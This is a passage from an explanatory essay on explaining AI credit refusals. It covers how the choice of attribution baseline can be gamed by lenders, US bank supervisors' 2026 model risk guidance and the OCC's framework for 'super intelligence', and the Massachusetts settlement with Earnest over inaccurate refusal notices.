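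This stops a lender from choosing a method for each applicant, but not from choosing a convenient method for everyone. A lender might notice that comparing applicants with all other applicants usually puts credit history first among the reasons, while comparing them with people at the pass mark usually puts card use first. Applicants can't lengthen their credit history quickly and are less likely to dispute it, so the lender might prefer the first comparison. A reviewer should therefore see the reasons that both baselines produce before the lender commits to one, and ask the lender to justify its choice.

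Lenders also need to check that the explanation method is suitable. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) includes validating that particular explanation techniques are reliable in the contexts where lenders use them. For an exact method, this would mean testing the software on models where each input's contribution is easy to calculate by hand, and checking whether the baseline produces realistic combinations of inputs.

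As another safeguard, Bordt and colleagues suggest using a model simple enough for people to understand directly. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to such models, although they knew of no research on how these perform in adversarial settings. The running example only partly supports them. Its formula fits on one line, yet the leading reason still changes with the baseline. However, if the lender published the formula, the applicant could calculate the effect of any change without relying on the lender's choice of reasons.

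### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors can inspect models that applicants never see. In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. This review resembles accountability, but the experts may all work for the bank.

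The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound. A bank could use exact attributions to check, for instance, whether a credit model relies heavily on an input that should hardly matter. But the guidance does not set enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, which would include giving false reasons in refusal letters.

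The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told national banks about the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The notice also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. That guidance had an appendix on safety and compliance. The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents.

The OCC addressed those systems in November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order.) The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses such as credit decisions and has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, auditability and independent challenge. A footnote refers examiners to the April guidance when a model is neither generative nor agentic. A conventional credit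 score would therefore fall under the April guidance, while the new framework is aimed at systems like the language model that replaced the loan officer.

Examiners may expect stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. A language model that refuses loans would probably need closer oversight than one that helps staff draft internal memos. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. Banks do not have to use it to assess their own systems.

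The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* had already raised this problem with the April guidance. It accepts that the 2011 guidance did not suit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It also notes that Congress's audit office had found the 2011 guidance to be a rule in substance, and predicts that examiners will keep asking banks questions after April.

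The November framework partly addresses this criticism. It lists factors for examiners to consider but does not specify what evidence would be enough. A bank therefore cannot cite it as proof that its explanations are adequate, and an examiner cannot use it to require an exact method. In practice, the bank's accountability depends on how closely an examiner looks and whether the examiner finds a breach of some other rule.

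### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated the student loan company Earnest Operations and reached a $2.5 million settlement with it. The office alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate refusal notices and had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

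ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a lending process at Earnest, a student loan company, with three algorithmic stages and "knockout rules". Attributing a credit score to its inputs cannot explain a refusal that a knockout rule produces by itself. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* reports that the state also alleged that Earnest's notices did not give the real basis for refusals because of limitations in its system's design. Employees could allegedly override the models without a written policy, so similar applicants could get different results.

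More precise attributions would have fixed the notices only if inaccurate estimates had caused the errors. If the system could not pass the deciding reason from the stage where it arose to the letter, Earnest could have calculated every contribution exactly and still sent the wrong reasons. The company would have needed a record of which rule, model or employee had decided each application.

The case ended in an assurance of discontinuance, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order. The allegations therefore remain unproven, and the case sets no precedent on how accurate an explanation must be. Under the settlement, Earnest must pay $2.5 million, adopt AI governance procedures, test its lending for discrimination every year and stop using certain inputs. It must also report its compliance to the attorney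 general, who can check those reports against the company's commitments.
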